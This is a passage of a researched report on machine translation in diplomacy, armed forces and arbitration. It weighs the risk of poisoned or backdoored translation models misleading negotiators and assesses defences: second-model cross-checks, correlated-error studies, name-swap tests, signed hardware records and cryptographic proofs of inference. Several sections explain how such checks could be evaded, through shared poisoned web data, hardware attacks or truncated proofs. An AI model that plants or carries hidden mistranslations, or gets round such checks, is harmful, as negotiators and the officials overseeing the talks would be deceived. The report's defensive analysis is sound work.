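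The State Department's older rules on translation mainly cover who is responsible for it. Under *Assignment of Interpreters to Official Visits and High-Level Meetings* (2004), the Office of Language Services arranges interpreters for high-level meetings. *Official Translations* (2004) allows the department to certify a translation as official only if that office's translators made or verified it. A machine translation could become official if one of the office's linguists verified it. But a desk officer who pastes a foreign minister's speech into StateChat isn't asking for an official translation, so the rule doesn't protect them.

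Newer guidance is meant to cover such cases. *Where We Are Heading*, an outline by Lee, the head of the language office, describes department-wide advice on which kinds of translation suit which purposes, which tools to use and how to post-edit (correct a machine's output by hand). The department was also revising its regulations to deal with AI.

A US Justice Department memo of 14 July 2025 encouraged agencies to use AI where they still needed translations, although the government's own guide calls for a human check, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025). The memo covers services for the public, not diplomacy.

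Machine translation can also make a ministry less dependent on the other side's English. MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate* recounts that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, at his confirmation hearing in January 2025, called Beijing's English translations "never right" and said that analysts should read the Chinese text. Soon afterwards the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, used the idiom *hao zi wei zhi* in a phone call with him. Beijing translated it as "act accordingly", but Chinese speakers often use the phrase to warn somebody to behave. An officer who knows no Chinese can now get another translation of such a phrase in seconds from a system that Beijing doesn't run.

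Experienced diplomats still prefer people to AI for the talks themselves. Grigory Karasin, a Russian senator and former ambassador in London, said in October 2026 that serious talks usually have two interpreters, one from each side, and that AI could not replace them (*Сенатор Карасин*, 2026, from the Russian state broadcaster RT). In November a candidate for UN Secretary-General said that AI could help translate documents but could not replace human contact in negotiations (RT, *Кандидат на пост Генсека ООН заявила, что ИИ не заменит дипломатов*, 2026). Both were describing custom or giving an opinion, and governments can ignore custom, as Witkoff did in 2025 when he relied on the Kremlin's interpreters.

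### The European Union and the United Nations

The European Commission built its own translation system, eTranslation, which gives raw machine output to EU staff and other eligible users. The Commission's translators may use this output or ignore it. Use of the system nearly quadrupled from 197 million pages in 2023 to 764 million in 2024. In 2025 it processed 890 million pages, according to the European Commission. The European Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026) shows that the Commission's translation department, DG Translation, produced about 2.5 million pages that year. Even if its translators had started every one of those pages from machine output, they would have checked less than 0.3 percent of what eTranslation produced.

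Texts with legal force get more attention from translators. In the Commission's figures, law-making, including international agreements, accounts for 57 percent of DG Translation's work. A trade agreement would therefore normally pass through its translators, but an official preparing for trade talks can read the other side's press through eTranslation without anyone checking the translation.

The Commission trained eTranslation on Euramis, the archive of the EU's own translations. Slides from DG Translation, published by ECSPM (2026), a platform that promotes multilingualism, put the archive at two billion sentences, with 400,000 added every day. An outsider who publishes poisoned web pages has no obvious way to get them into the archive, but a contractor might. Outside contractors produced 36 percent of DG Translation's output in 2025, and finished translations go into the archive automatically.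 Commission staff keep certain sensitive texts from contractors and check their work, so a planted word would have to get past someone who reads both languages, which is harder than getting past the automatic filters in the poisoning experiments.

UN translators use a set of online tools called eLUNa. According to the United Nations, it includes a machine translation tool developed by the World Intellectual Property Organization. How thoroughly a translation is checked can depend on who ordered it. In a 2018 paper, the telecommunications agency ITU expected translations of documents for treaty meetings to be of high quality, but it generally let the requesting office choose the stages of editing and revision based on the budget and deadline.

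Both organisations still employ people to interpret. *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025) describes one interpreting service's search for a machine it could test in six languages. Many of the products the service found only helped human interpreters, and others covered only part of the process of turning speech into translated speech. Aids for interpreters are spreading. The Brussels Times' *How is AI shaping the interpreting profession* describes one that detects the language being spoken and picks the right glossary. Its makers want it to cover all 24 official EU languages. In *The Relevance, Usability and Acceptance of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Toader (2026) studied speech recognition as an aid for Romanian interpreters at the European Parliament. Interpreters still listen to the speaker when they glance at a number on a screen, so these aids leave the two-interpreter rule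 mostly intact.

### Armies that have run short of linguists

Armed forces have a stronger reason to use machine translation, because they are short of linguists. Michal Rahimi gives the figures in *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026). In 2016 fewer than 500 people across the three British services had a professional command of a foreign language. Under US guidelines, at least 80 percent of special operations troops should have some ability in a foreign language, but in 2023 only three of the Army's eight active-duty formations met the target. England made language exams optional for sixteen-year-olds in 2004, and later defence cuts reduced funding for language training. The US Army has also misassigned some of its linguists. One Arabic linguist recalled that half of his team in Iraq had been trained in Korean.

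Software now fills some of the gap. The US Army offered firms a contract to build translation tools for little-known languages of the Indo-Pacific, and NATO has set up an AI translation department. An Army school that teaches officers from Latin America translated its whole staff course into their language in a few weeks, which it had never managed before, according to BriefGlance's *Pentagon's AI Gambit Slashes Year-Long Task to Mere Weeks*. That account relies on Lilt, which makes the software, and its satisfied customer. A Lilt survey reported by SecurityBrief found that 79 percent of respondents planned to keep a person involved in AI translation, while only 1.8 percent sent out raw output. Those plans are not binding, and Lilt has an interest in making users of AI translation look careful.

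Rahimi accepts that machines translate more text than people, faster and more cheaply, and are good enough for low-stakes documents, but objects to using them for anything more. Models do worst in languages with little text online, which are often the ones an army suddenly needs. Swahili, with some 200 million speakers, still lacks enough training data. People can correct errors, but a machine translation may need up to three corrections per sentence, which is too slow for a military campaign. Linguists also do work that never appears in a transcript. An Israeli interrogator believed a suspect because of a hand gesture, which gave investigators time to discover that the man's mother was the culprit.

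Some of this evidence is dated. Rahimi cites the failure of machine translation in the Bosnian war of the 1990s and trials of the Phraselator, a handheld device that American troops used in Iraq. Neither is strong evidence about current language models. Korean word order, another of Rahimi's examples, is no longer a serious obstacle. The points about gestures, scarce languages and the time needed for checking are less dated, and the head of the Israeli army's intelligence language school drew a similar lesson from Gaza. He said in 2025 that it had been wrong to think technology could replace people in language work, and that the army would recruit more people to do it.

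The case for using machine translation anyway depends on a unit's alternatives. A patrol that meets a village elder and has no linguist can use an app, hire a local who speaks some English, or go without. A rough translation now may be more useful than a good one next week. Armies have also had trouble with the loyalty of local interpreters, much as Venice did with its dragomans, whereas a model has no family ties to a rival embassy. If a machine had translated Hitler's German at Berchtesgaden, Chamberlain would at least have had a rough record of his own.

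Independence from the other side's interpreter is the best of these arguments for a negotiator, but its strength depends on the language. Machine translation helps least in languages where the human alternatives are also worst. PeaceRep, a research group on peace processes, used Google Translate on a local peace agreement written in Urdu. The translation conveyed that one provision was about a ceasefire, but not the significance of the Pashto word *taega*, which also invoked the authority of traditional leaders. A mediator relying on that translation would have known that the fighting was to stop but not who guaranteed it, and might have left the guarantors out of the next meeting.

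Machine translation is usually worth the risk for a first reading of captured papers or a conversation that would otherwise not take place. A local ceasefire agreement still needs a fluent reader, even if an app is faster, because both sides will act on its exact terms.

### Companies and arbitration

Companies have gone further than governments in using machines to interpret for them. The Brussels Times' *I wouldn't recommend anyone in their 20s study interpreting* reports that DeepL, a German translation company, sells live voice translation for business meetings and added Mandarin, Ukrainian and Romanian in July 2025. A purchasing manager can now negotiate with a supplier in China with no interpreter on either side. The two companies generally decide whether anyone checks the translation, unless a contract or local law requires a check.

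The written rules on translation in arbitration contain little about machine translation. The International Bar Association's widely used rules on evidence (2020) require a party that submits a document in another language to attach a translation marked as such, but do not specify who or what must produce it. In practice the other party checks the translation, because it can challenge one that hurts its case. In 2024 the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center issued guidelines warning participants not to put confidential material into an AI tool without checking how the tool will handle it.

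That arrangement works fairly well in a dispute, because each side pays someone to look for mistakes in the other's documents. But both managers may want to believe the translation while they are still negotiating the contract.

### Interpreters who read from a screen

An organisation that hires a human interpreter may still get a machine translation. *AI and Fraud in the Booth*, published on 27 November 2026 on rpstranslations, a blog for professional interpreters, describes two events at which people hired as conference interpreters secretly read out machine translations from their laptops. Colleagues in other booths became suspicious because of long delays, repeated mistakes with names and places, and cultural references that made no sense. When confronted, the readers admitted it and reportedly boasted that the software let them sound like native speakers of both languages.

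In a third case, which the blogger witnessed in person, an interpreter hired for consecutive work translated from a live on-screen transcript of the speech.

This evidence is thin, because both booth cases are second-hand and the blogger names no event, date, language or person. Nothing in the post suggests that either event was a negotiation. The blogger also campaigns for human interpreting, so has a reason to publicise such stories. Still, the details are plausible, because speech translation systems do lag behind speakers and get names wrong. Interpreters also have an incentive to use them, since they earn the same fee for much easier work. There are probably other cases, but nobody knows how common the practice is.

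Suppose each delegation in the arms talks brings an interpreter, and both interpreters quietly use the same popular translation service. The exporter says "will suspend", but the model translates it as "may suspend", and his interpreter reads that out. The neighbour's interpreter should be listening to the original, but she looks at her own screen, sees "may suspend" and concludes that her colleague got it right. Both delegates believe that two people have checked the sentence, but both interpreters relied on the same model.

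An interpreter who reads from a transcript faces a narrower problem. She still does the translating, so a corrupted translation model can't affect her, but if the speech recogniser drops "until the inspection is complete", she will leave it out too. An attacker with a sound prepared to confuse a common recogniser could mislead two skilled interpreters who both rely on it.

The State Department's rule that its language office arranges the interpreters doesn't by itself prevent them from using outside software, because the rule only governs who interprets. A delegation could ban such software in the room, or allow it and require interpreters to say which service they use. Disclosure is probably easier to enforce, because interpreters have good reasons to look up terms and numbers, and a total ban would encourage them to hide it.

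### What a translation service learns

Anyone who secretly uses a cloud service also sends the conversation to a company that neither delegation has approved. The operator of any such service can see more than the finished text.

| What the exporter's delegation enters | What the operator could infer |
|---|---|
| Three versions of the offer, suspending deliveries for 30, 60 and 90 days | How far the exporter may be willing to go |
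| A glossary with a term nobody has yet used in the talks | A proposal that is still to come |
| A request to make the refusal sound regretful | That the exporter wants the talks to continue |
| "We will end deliveries", sent for back-translation | The misunderstanding that worries him most |

The last two rows show that a delegation using a translator carefully, by briefing the model and back-translating the sentences it worries about, reveals its priorities to the service's operator. If the neighbour uses the same service, the operator can see both sides' limits and knows whether a deal is possible before either delegate does.

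A translation service can also expose text through carelessness, without an attacker. In September 2017 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that anyone could use Google to find text that people had entered into the free website Translate.com. The material included dismissal notices, plans for job cuts and outsourcing, passwords and contracts, and some of it came from the oil company Statoil. The users had not realised that the site kept what they typed.

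Governments have responded mainly by controlling which services their staff may use. The Technology Modernization Fund, which financed the State Department's programme, says one reason for building a secure tool is that diplomats handle a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, which public AI tools lack the controls to protect. Several governments have also banned particular foreign services. Australia barred the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, and the Czech government banned them from its public administration that July. These bans apply to all uses of DeepSeek's products, including translation.

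Such bans prevent leaks better than they prevent manipulation. A ministry that runs a foreign company's open model on its own computers prevents leaks but keeps any backdoor in the model. The bans also do not address the use of an interpreter's own laptop.

A different drawback of relying on a domestic supplier is that access can end for reasons unrelated to translation. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the American company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company asked that its model not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). Such a dispute could force a delegation to switch, in the middle of a negotiation, from a model it had tested thoroughly to another.

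### The record of incidents

There is no widely known case of anyone deliberately altering a translation model to mislead a negotiator. The well-known incidents are mistakes. In February 2025 the Japanese public broadcaster NHK found that its automatic subtitles, which relied on Google Translate, had used the Chinese name, the Diaoyu Islands, for the Senkaku Islands. Japan controls the islands and China claims them. NHK ended the service, as *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026) recounts. An attacker might have introduced the same error to embarrass Japan, but nothing suggests that this one was deliberate.

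The same collection includes two American police stops that come closer to a negotiation, because one party wanted the other's agreement. In Kansas in 2017, a trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver whether he could search the car. The app produced *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" The driver agreed, and the trooper found about fourteen pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A federal court suppressed the evidence because the driver had not clearly consented to a search. Translating the Spanish back with Google Translate gave "Can I find the car?", so the trooper could have caught the mistake in a few seconds.

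In 2018 the Pennsylvania trooper obtained consent to a search in the same way, although he had a professionally translated consent form in his vehicle. An appeal court upheld the suppression of that evidence in 2021. These rulings show how a party to a deal made through an app could later argue that it never agreed to the machine's translation. That argument might not defeat the deal, because criminal courts protect suspects more strictly than contract law protects companies.

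In an interview with The Foreign Service Journal, which the American diplomats' association publishes, Kelsey D. Atherton warned of a translation tool "being corrupted to intentionally produce miscommunication", but gave no example.

On one reading of this record, the threat is speculative. Poisoning a model takes long preparation and may not work on the sentence that matters, while a government that wants to know or influence the other side's position has easier methods, such as bugging the delegation's hotel. Most high-level talks still use human interpreters, so an attacker would have few chances to change what a delegate hears. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on test sentences, but never on real talks.

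The other reading is that an attack would be hard to detect. NHK's error came to light because the subtitles were public and many viewers knew both names, and the police cases because a court had a record of the exchange and interpreters to examine it. Confidential talks have no public audience or court to check the translation. A delegate who received a false refusal would most likely blame the other government, and a ministry that discovered tampering might keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or to watch what the attacker did next.

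The lack of reported attacks is fairly reassuring about summit meetings, where two human interpreters and several advisers would have had to miss an altered translation. It is very weak evidence about the hundreds of millions of pages that officials read in unedited machine translation, because hardly anyone compares those with the originals.

Atherton advises officials to make and keep their own recordings of public events, as a check on AI distortions. A delegation could likewise store each source text with its translation and the name and version of the model. For speech it would also need the original audio, but the other side may not agree to be recorded.

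## Checking one translation model with another

A delegation that has kept the other side's original words can check the translation by having a second model translate them. The check is based on the two-interpreter rule, but software has no loyalty to either side, so the delegation relying on it has to choose the second model, run it and write its instructions itself.

### A procedure in four steps

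Suppose each side in the arms talks sends its statements with a translation from its own model. The neighbour's delegation could check the exporter's statements as follows:

1. Keep the source text exactly as the exporter wrote it or, if he spoke, a recording from the neighbour's own microphone.
2. Translate the source text with a model that the neighbour has chosen, without showing that model the exporter's translation.
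3. Compare the two translations.
4. Send any difference in meaning to someone who reads both languages, before anyone answers the statement or relies on it.

The exporter's delegation does the same with the neighbour's statements.

Unlike back-translation, a second model gives the neighbour's delegate two texts to compare in her own language. If one has "will suspend" and the other "may suspend", she can see the difference herself. She can also see a rude form of "you" that would disappear in a back-translation into English. She still needs the bilingual reader to tell her which version is right, but he has to read only the sentences where the models differ, so a delegation with one linguist can check far more text.

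Two models can't do everything that two interpreters can, such as ask the speaker what he meant. Models may also share a tendency, such as the drift towards middling politeness that Havaldar, Stein and colleagues measured, so both could soften an insult and appear to confirm each other. If the second model is a cloud service, another company can read the talks.

### How much a second model adds

Suppose each of two models, used alone, misses 10 percent of distortions. Out of 1,000 distorted sentences, the first misses 100. If the second model's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1 percent of all distortions get past both. But if both models tend to fail on the same sentences, the second might miss 60 of the 100. Then 6 percent get past both, and adding the second model reduces the missed distortions by less than half.

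Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for false claims that two models both accept, which applies equally to missed distortions. If the models miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated. When each model misses 10 percent, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. The 6 percent in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, while a correlation of 0.25 would give about 3 percent.

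A weaker second model can therefore be as useful as a better one. If it missed 30 percent of distortions, but its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, the share missed by both models would again be 3 percent.

### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this question when they began to run separately written versions of the same program side by side. The Airbus A310 had two for its wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected itself if the two programs disagreed. The method assumes that programmers who work separately make unrelated mistakes.

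Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. The researchers then ran a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

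Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, when unrelated mistakes would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that the researchers first examined all appeared in programs from both universities. In one of these faults, programmers checking whether three points lay on a straight line allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

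Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Another possibility was that ordinary testing removes individual mistakes and leaves the shared ones. Translation models may have the same problem, since their developers use many of the same public tests. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they were cautious about how far the result applied, since it came from one small program, and they did not reject the method altogether.

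### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one large set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In another set, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

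A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers who compared them knew of no public statement that the two were related. A delegation that used one to check the other would have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation.

The 60 percent in that study is the chance that two wrong answers match, whereas the 60 percent in the earlier example was the chance that the second model is wrong at all. Both matter when a delegate compares translations, because she will notice the first model's error if the second model translates the sentence correctly or makes a different mistake.

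Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models that graded other models' answers also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent against 41). A delegation that asks a third model to choose between two translations could get a biased answer for the same reason.

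Choosing the second model from a different family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading them, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another method it did not fall. Disagreement between two models exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate one's errors.

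Those studies used multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. Evidence from translation itself is more encouraging. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, had four leading models translate 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Software flagged the 1,203 translations that differed most from three published human versions, and a panel of three other models judged them. In 150 passages, at least one translation contained a major error. In 132 of these passages, only one of the four models made such an error. Two models did in 17 passages, and three did in one.

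Some of the errors were the kind that would matter in a treaty. In one passage, the daughters of Māra, the Buddha's tempter, promise to tie up a man and bring him under their father's power. One translation had them tie up their father instead. If a model confused the parties to an agreement in this way, comparing its translation with a second model's would have a good chance of exposing the mistake.

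The figures probably overstate how much two good models differ. The panel did not judge 322 of the 600 translations of those 150 passages, because they were closer to the human versions. One model, Grok 4.3, made 116 of the 169 major errors. Almost any of the other three would have been a useful check on Grok, but that is weaker evidence of how well they would check one another.

### Poison that reaches both models

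Two developers who collect text from the web will collect many of the same pages. If an attacker has planted false translations of the depot's name on some of those pages, both developers' models may learn the error. Suppose each model then mistranslates the name in 90 percent of sentences, independently of the other. Comparing the two will expose only one in ten of the first model's false translations. If each model mistranslates the name in only 20 percent of sentences, the comparison will expose four in five. A more reliable attack is therefore harder to detect by this method.

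Poison can also spread through synthetic training pairs, which can carry one model's errors into another's training data. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports a related problem with accidental errors, in which a backup model with the same training data and design often invented text when the first model did. Using a backup from a different model family almost eliminated some of these failures, including translations that kept repeating the same words.

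A delegation should therefore ask where a model's training data came from, as well as which company made it. A model trained on a ministry's own archive would be a good choice for the second model. So would an older model finished before the depot was in the news, even if it is less accurate.

The procedure works best against a false translation that the exporter has typed in, because the neighbour's model never receives it. The table shows how the result could vary with other attacks.

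| Source of the distortion | The second model can expose it if | It may repeat the distortion if |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights or hidden instructions | It comes from a different supplier | Both sides use the same service or model file |
| Poisoned training data | It learned from other text | Both developers collected the same pages |
| False glossary entry | It works without that glossary | Both models receive the glossary |
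| Instruction hidden in the source text | It receives only the visible text | Both models receive the whole file |
| Sound added to speech | It has its own microphone and a different recogniser | Both systems use the room's audio feed |

### Automatic scores and changed names

A delegation with hundreds of pages to check may want software to compare the two translations. Standard scoring methods similarly compare a translation with a second version that is assumed to be correct. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tested what happens when the second version is wrong. They took human-edited translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean, corrupted them in seven ways and checked whether the scores fell.

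Changed names were the worst problem. When the corrupted version contained the fewest swapped names, often only one, the two best scores rated it above the correct version in 38 and 30 percent of cases. An older score, which counts matching strings of letters, did so every time. When a "not" was added or missing, the two best scores rated the wrong version higher in only 7 and 4 percent of cases. But their ratings fell only slightly on average, so a program that raised an alarm only at a large drop might miss the change.

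Combining the scores with quality estimation did not solve the problem. The difference between one of the best scores and its quality estimation counterpart was no better than chance at detecting changed names. But a person comparing two versions can see a swapped name at once. A simple program could also list the names, numbers and dates in each version and mark any that don't match.

The same study gives a reason not to give the neighbour's model the exporter's translation. When the researchers gave a translation model a corrupted translation alongside the source text, a changed name barely affected its output, but the other six kinds of corruption changed it considerably.

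Quality estimation can also work without a second translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, by the same three researchers, separates judgments that need the source text from those that don't. A reader needs the source to judge whether a translation has kept the meaning, but can judge fluency, or whether a name stays the same throughout, from the translation alone. The neighbour's delegate can already judge fluency and consistency herself, but she needs help checking the meaning, where the scores are less reliable.

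In a 2021 contest to detect critical translation errors, such as a wrong number, the best system's verdicts for English to German had a correlation of only 0.55 with the correct ones, according to *INVAR-Agri*. Fluent errors such as "may suspend" are hard to score because they change little of the sentence. Developers also increasingly build scoring systems and translation models on the same language models, so the two may share weaknesses.

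### Asking both texts the same questions

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) replaces the single score with questions. A language model lists the facts in the source text and writes questions about them. It answers the questions once from the source text and once from a back-translation of the target text, and the software compares the answers. For the exporter's offer, the model might ask what will happen to deliveries and how long that will last. If the translation omits "until the inspection is complete", the model can't answer the second question from the back-translation.

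In a test on medical translations in which professionals had marked the errors, the method correctly accepted or rejected 75.8 percent of the translations, compared with 59.6 to 68.9 percent for the other automatic checks. Under a stricter setting, which rejected a translation for a single mismatched answer, accuracy fell to 42.2 percent, probably because good translations often produced differently worded answers.

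The method has two weaknesses that matter in a negotiation. First, it had trouble detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" to "very small", and might also miss a weakened promise. A delegate could reduce that risk by adding her own question, such as "Is the exporter obliged to suspend deliveries?" Second, the back-translation could hide an error by reversing it. The researchers argued that a good system was unlikely to do this, which is reasonable for accidental errors but not for a fault planted in both directions. The back-translation should therefore come from a separate model.

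In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), the same researchers compared the questions with three other aids. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether 20 Spanish translations of Covid-19 advice were safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the translations were unsafe. Each person decided first without help and then with one of the aids.

| Aid | Right decisions | Right decisions that became wrong |
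|---|---|---|
| Questions with both sets of answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| A language model's explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Errors highlighted by quality estimation | 64.7% | 10.0% |

The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Both let people compare English with English and decide for themselves, while the explanations more often led people to abandon a correct decision. With most of the aids, people recognised good translations more reliably than dangerous ones. Even with the questions, they made the wrong decision nearly a quarter of the time, so these aids are better used to choose what to send to a linguist than to replace the linguist.

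### Changing one name and translating again

A delegation can also test a model against itself. The exporter translates "We will suspend deliveries to the depot until the inspection is complete" twice, once with the depot's real name and once with the name of another depot. The two translations should differ only in the name. If the model changes "will" to "may" only when the real name appears, he can see that other words differ even though he can't read them.

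Software testers have used several versions of this idea to find ordinary faults in translation systems. *SemMT* (2020) describes two tools, SIT and TransRepair, that replace one word with a similar one and check that the translations are similar. A third, PatInv, changes the meaning of a sentence and reports a fault if the translation stays the same. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) describes a method that puts the same phrase in different contexts and reports a fault if its translations differ by more than a set limit. Lowering the limit finds more faults but raises more false alarms.

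In a negotiation, the most useful change to a test sentence may be to swap the parties. The exporter could translate both "The exporter will pay the neighbour" and "The neighbour will pay the exporter". If one translation contains a firm promise and the other a vague one, the model's output favours one party. This test needs no second model, so errors that two models share don't weaken it.

The test has other limits. In many languages, a different name changes the endings of nearby words, so the substitute should match the original in gender and number. A model that weakens every promise, whoever makes it, will pass the test. A model whose backdoor needs two names in the same sentence will also pass, unless the tester happens to change one of them. The operator of a cloud service could also notice a series of nearly identical sentences and translate them all honestly.

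There is little evidence on how often such tests would catch planted mistranslations. The closest evidence comes from the paraphrase check that Sun, Li and colleagues tested in 2023, but they apparently tried it only on much cruder changes than replacing "will" with "may".

### False alarms in the room and on paper

Two correct translations can differ in many ways, so most differences will be harmless. Of the 1,203 Pali translations that the software flagged, the panel considered 865 (72 percent) valid. Those 865 were about 13 percent of all the translations in the study. Pali scripture allows more readings than a modern contract, so the rate might be lower in a negotiation. But the software flagged only unusually large differences, whereas a negotiator also cares about a single changed word.

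If the check wrongly flagged 13 percent of clauses, a draft treaty of 300 clauses would produce about 39 false alarms. A linguist who spent five minutes on each would need a little over three hours. Signing the wrong text would be much worse, so delegations can reasonably make the check very sensitive for written drafts.

Models could do some of the sorting before the linguist starts. In a sample of 300 Pali translations, a panel of models agreed with a human judge on 10 of the 15 major errors. The panel never called a major error valid or a valid translation a major error, so the disagreements about major errors were only over how serious they were. The sample had only 15 major errors, so a delegation shouldn't rely on the panel to dismiss differences, but it could use the panel to decide which ones the linguist should read first.

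The same false-alarm rate would be too high for live talks. A delegate might speak about 100 sentences in a quarter of an hour, which would mean 13 unnecessary interruptions, nearly one a minute. Each would also suggest to the speaker that somebody suspected his interpreter or software.

A live check should therefore interrupt only for a short list of differences, such as a missing or added "not" or a change to a word of obligation, a number, a date or a name, and can save the rest for the next break. That delay would do little harm if the delegates were still exploring terms, but a false refusal could end the talks before the break. The neighbour's delegate could guard against this by waiting until someone had checked any refusal before responding to it.

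If the alarms come too often, she will start to ignore them. A counterpart could keep triggering them by speaking in long, ambiguous sentences that the two models are likely to translate differently, until her delegation switches the check off.

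## Checking the translation model itself

Two sides that could examine one translation model together, and satisfy themselves that it was honest, would have less need to compare the output of two. They would have to establish three things:

1. The model is the one they agreed on.
2. It ran unaltered on the words the delegates gave it.
3. It has no hidden behaviour.

Good methods exist for identifying a model and for checking that it ran as agreed. Ruling out hidden behaviour is much harder.

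### Fingerprints and signed records

Delegations can check that they hold the same model by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports that hashing models with seven to nine billion weights took about a minute. The delegations should also hash the standing instructions, the glossary and the software that runs the model, because a change to any of these can change a translation.

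A matching hash doesn't show which file a server used. If the exporter hosts the arms talks, it could let the neighbour inspect the agreed file and then run a different one. Secure hardware is meant to prevent this by keeping a program and its data in encrypted memory that the machine's owner can't read or alter. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware also signs a measurement of the software it has loaded. The signature traces back to the manufacturer, so someone elsewhere can verify what is running.

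Duddu and He extended these signatures to individual answers. Their system hashes the instructions, the model, the input and the output together, then signs the result along with a random number that the person checking has just supplied, so that the server can't reuse an old record. If the exporter's server changed "will suspend" to "may suspend" after the model had finished, the neighbour's technician would find that the sentence on her screen didn't match the signed hash. Hashing and signing added less than 0.2 percent to the running time. In earlier benchmarks that they cite, the overhead of using secure hardware was below 7 percent.

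The delegations still have to trust the chip makers. *PAL*M* (2026), which describes a similar system, assumes that Intel's processors and NVIDIA's graphics chips work as intended. A government that distrusts the United States might not accept assurances from two American companies, and the other side might not accept a chip from that government's own industry.

The machine's owner may also be able to break the protection. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) cites two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device inserted between the processor and its memory, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites another, WireTap. The host of a negotiation has the physical access these attacks need. *AMD SEV-SNP* also cites a 2026 attack that uses only software to extract the secret behind the signing keys of one generation of AMD server processors. With such a key, an attacker could sign a record of a translation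 that the model never made.

Even a genuine record starts only when the words reach the chip. It can't show that the microphone passed on what the delegate said.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A cryptographic proof takes the place of the chip maker's signature. The server publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works much like a hash. With each translation, it sends a proof that those weights produced the target text from the source text. Anyone can check the proof without running the model.

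These proofs take a lot of computation, but proving times have fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds for a model with seven billion weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports 92.5 seconds on one graphics card for a model with 32 billion weights and a text of 4,096 tokens, or word pieces. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents at public prices. The proof is about 140 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. A delegation could easily afford this for a treaty draft, but proving is probably too slow for conversation.

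The proof covers only a version of the model that Solberg converted to whole numbers. The conversion was needed because models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly with the software and with how many requests the server handles at once. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the converted version's first choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3 percent of the time. Converted versions of two other models scored within two points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Solberg did not test translation, so delegations would have to test the converted version's translations themselves.

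They would also need to know exactly what a proof covers. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, so a company could use it with a secret model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read its input. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a reply that the server cuts short still passes the check as a shorter reply. If so, a dishonest server could drop "until the inspection is complete" from the end of the exporter's offer and still supply a valid proof. Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have.

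Song's own system works with models in their usual form and saves time by checking random samples of the computation. At its default settings, a server could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without failing the check. Song chose that limit to catch companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the text from what the system is meant to detect. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the tokens would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work and still wouldn't protect a single word, such as "will", from being changed.

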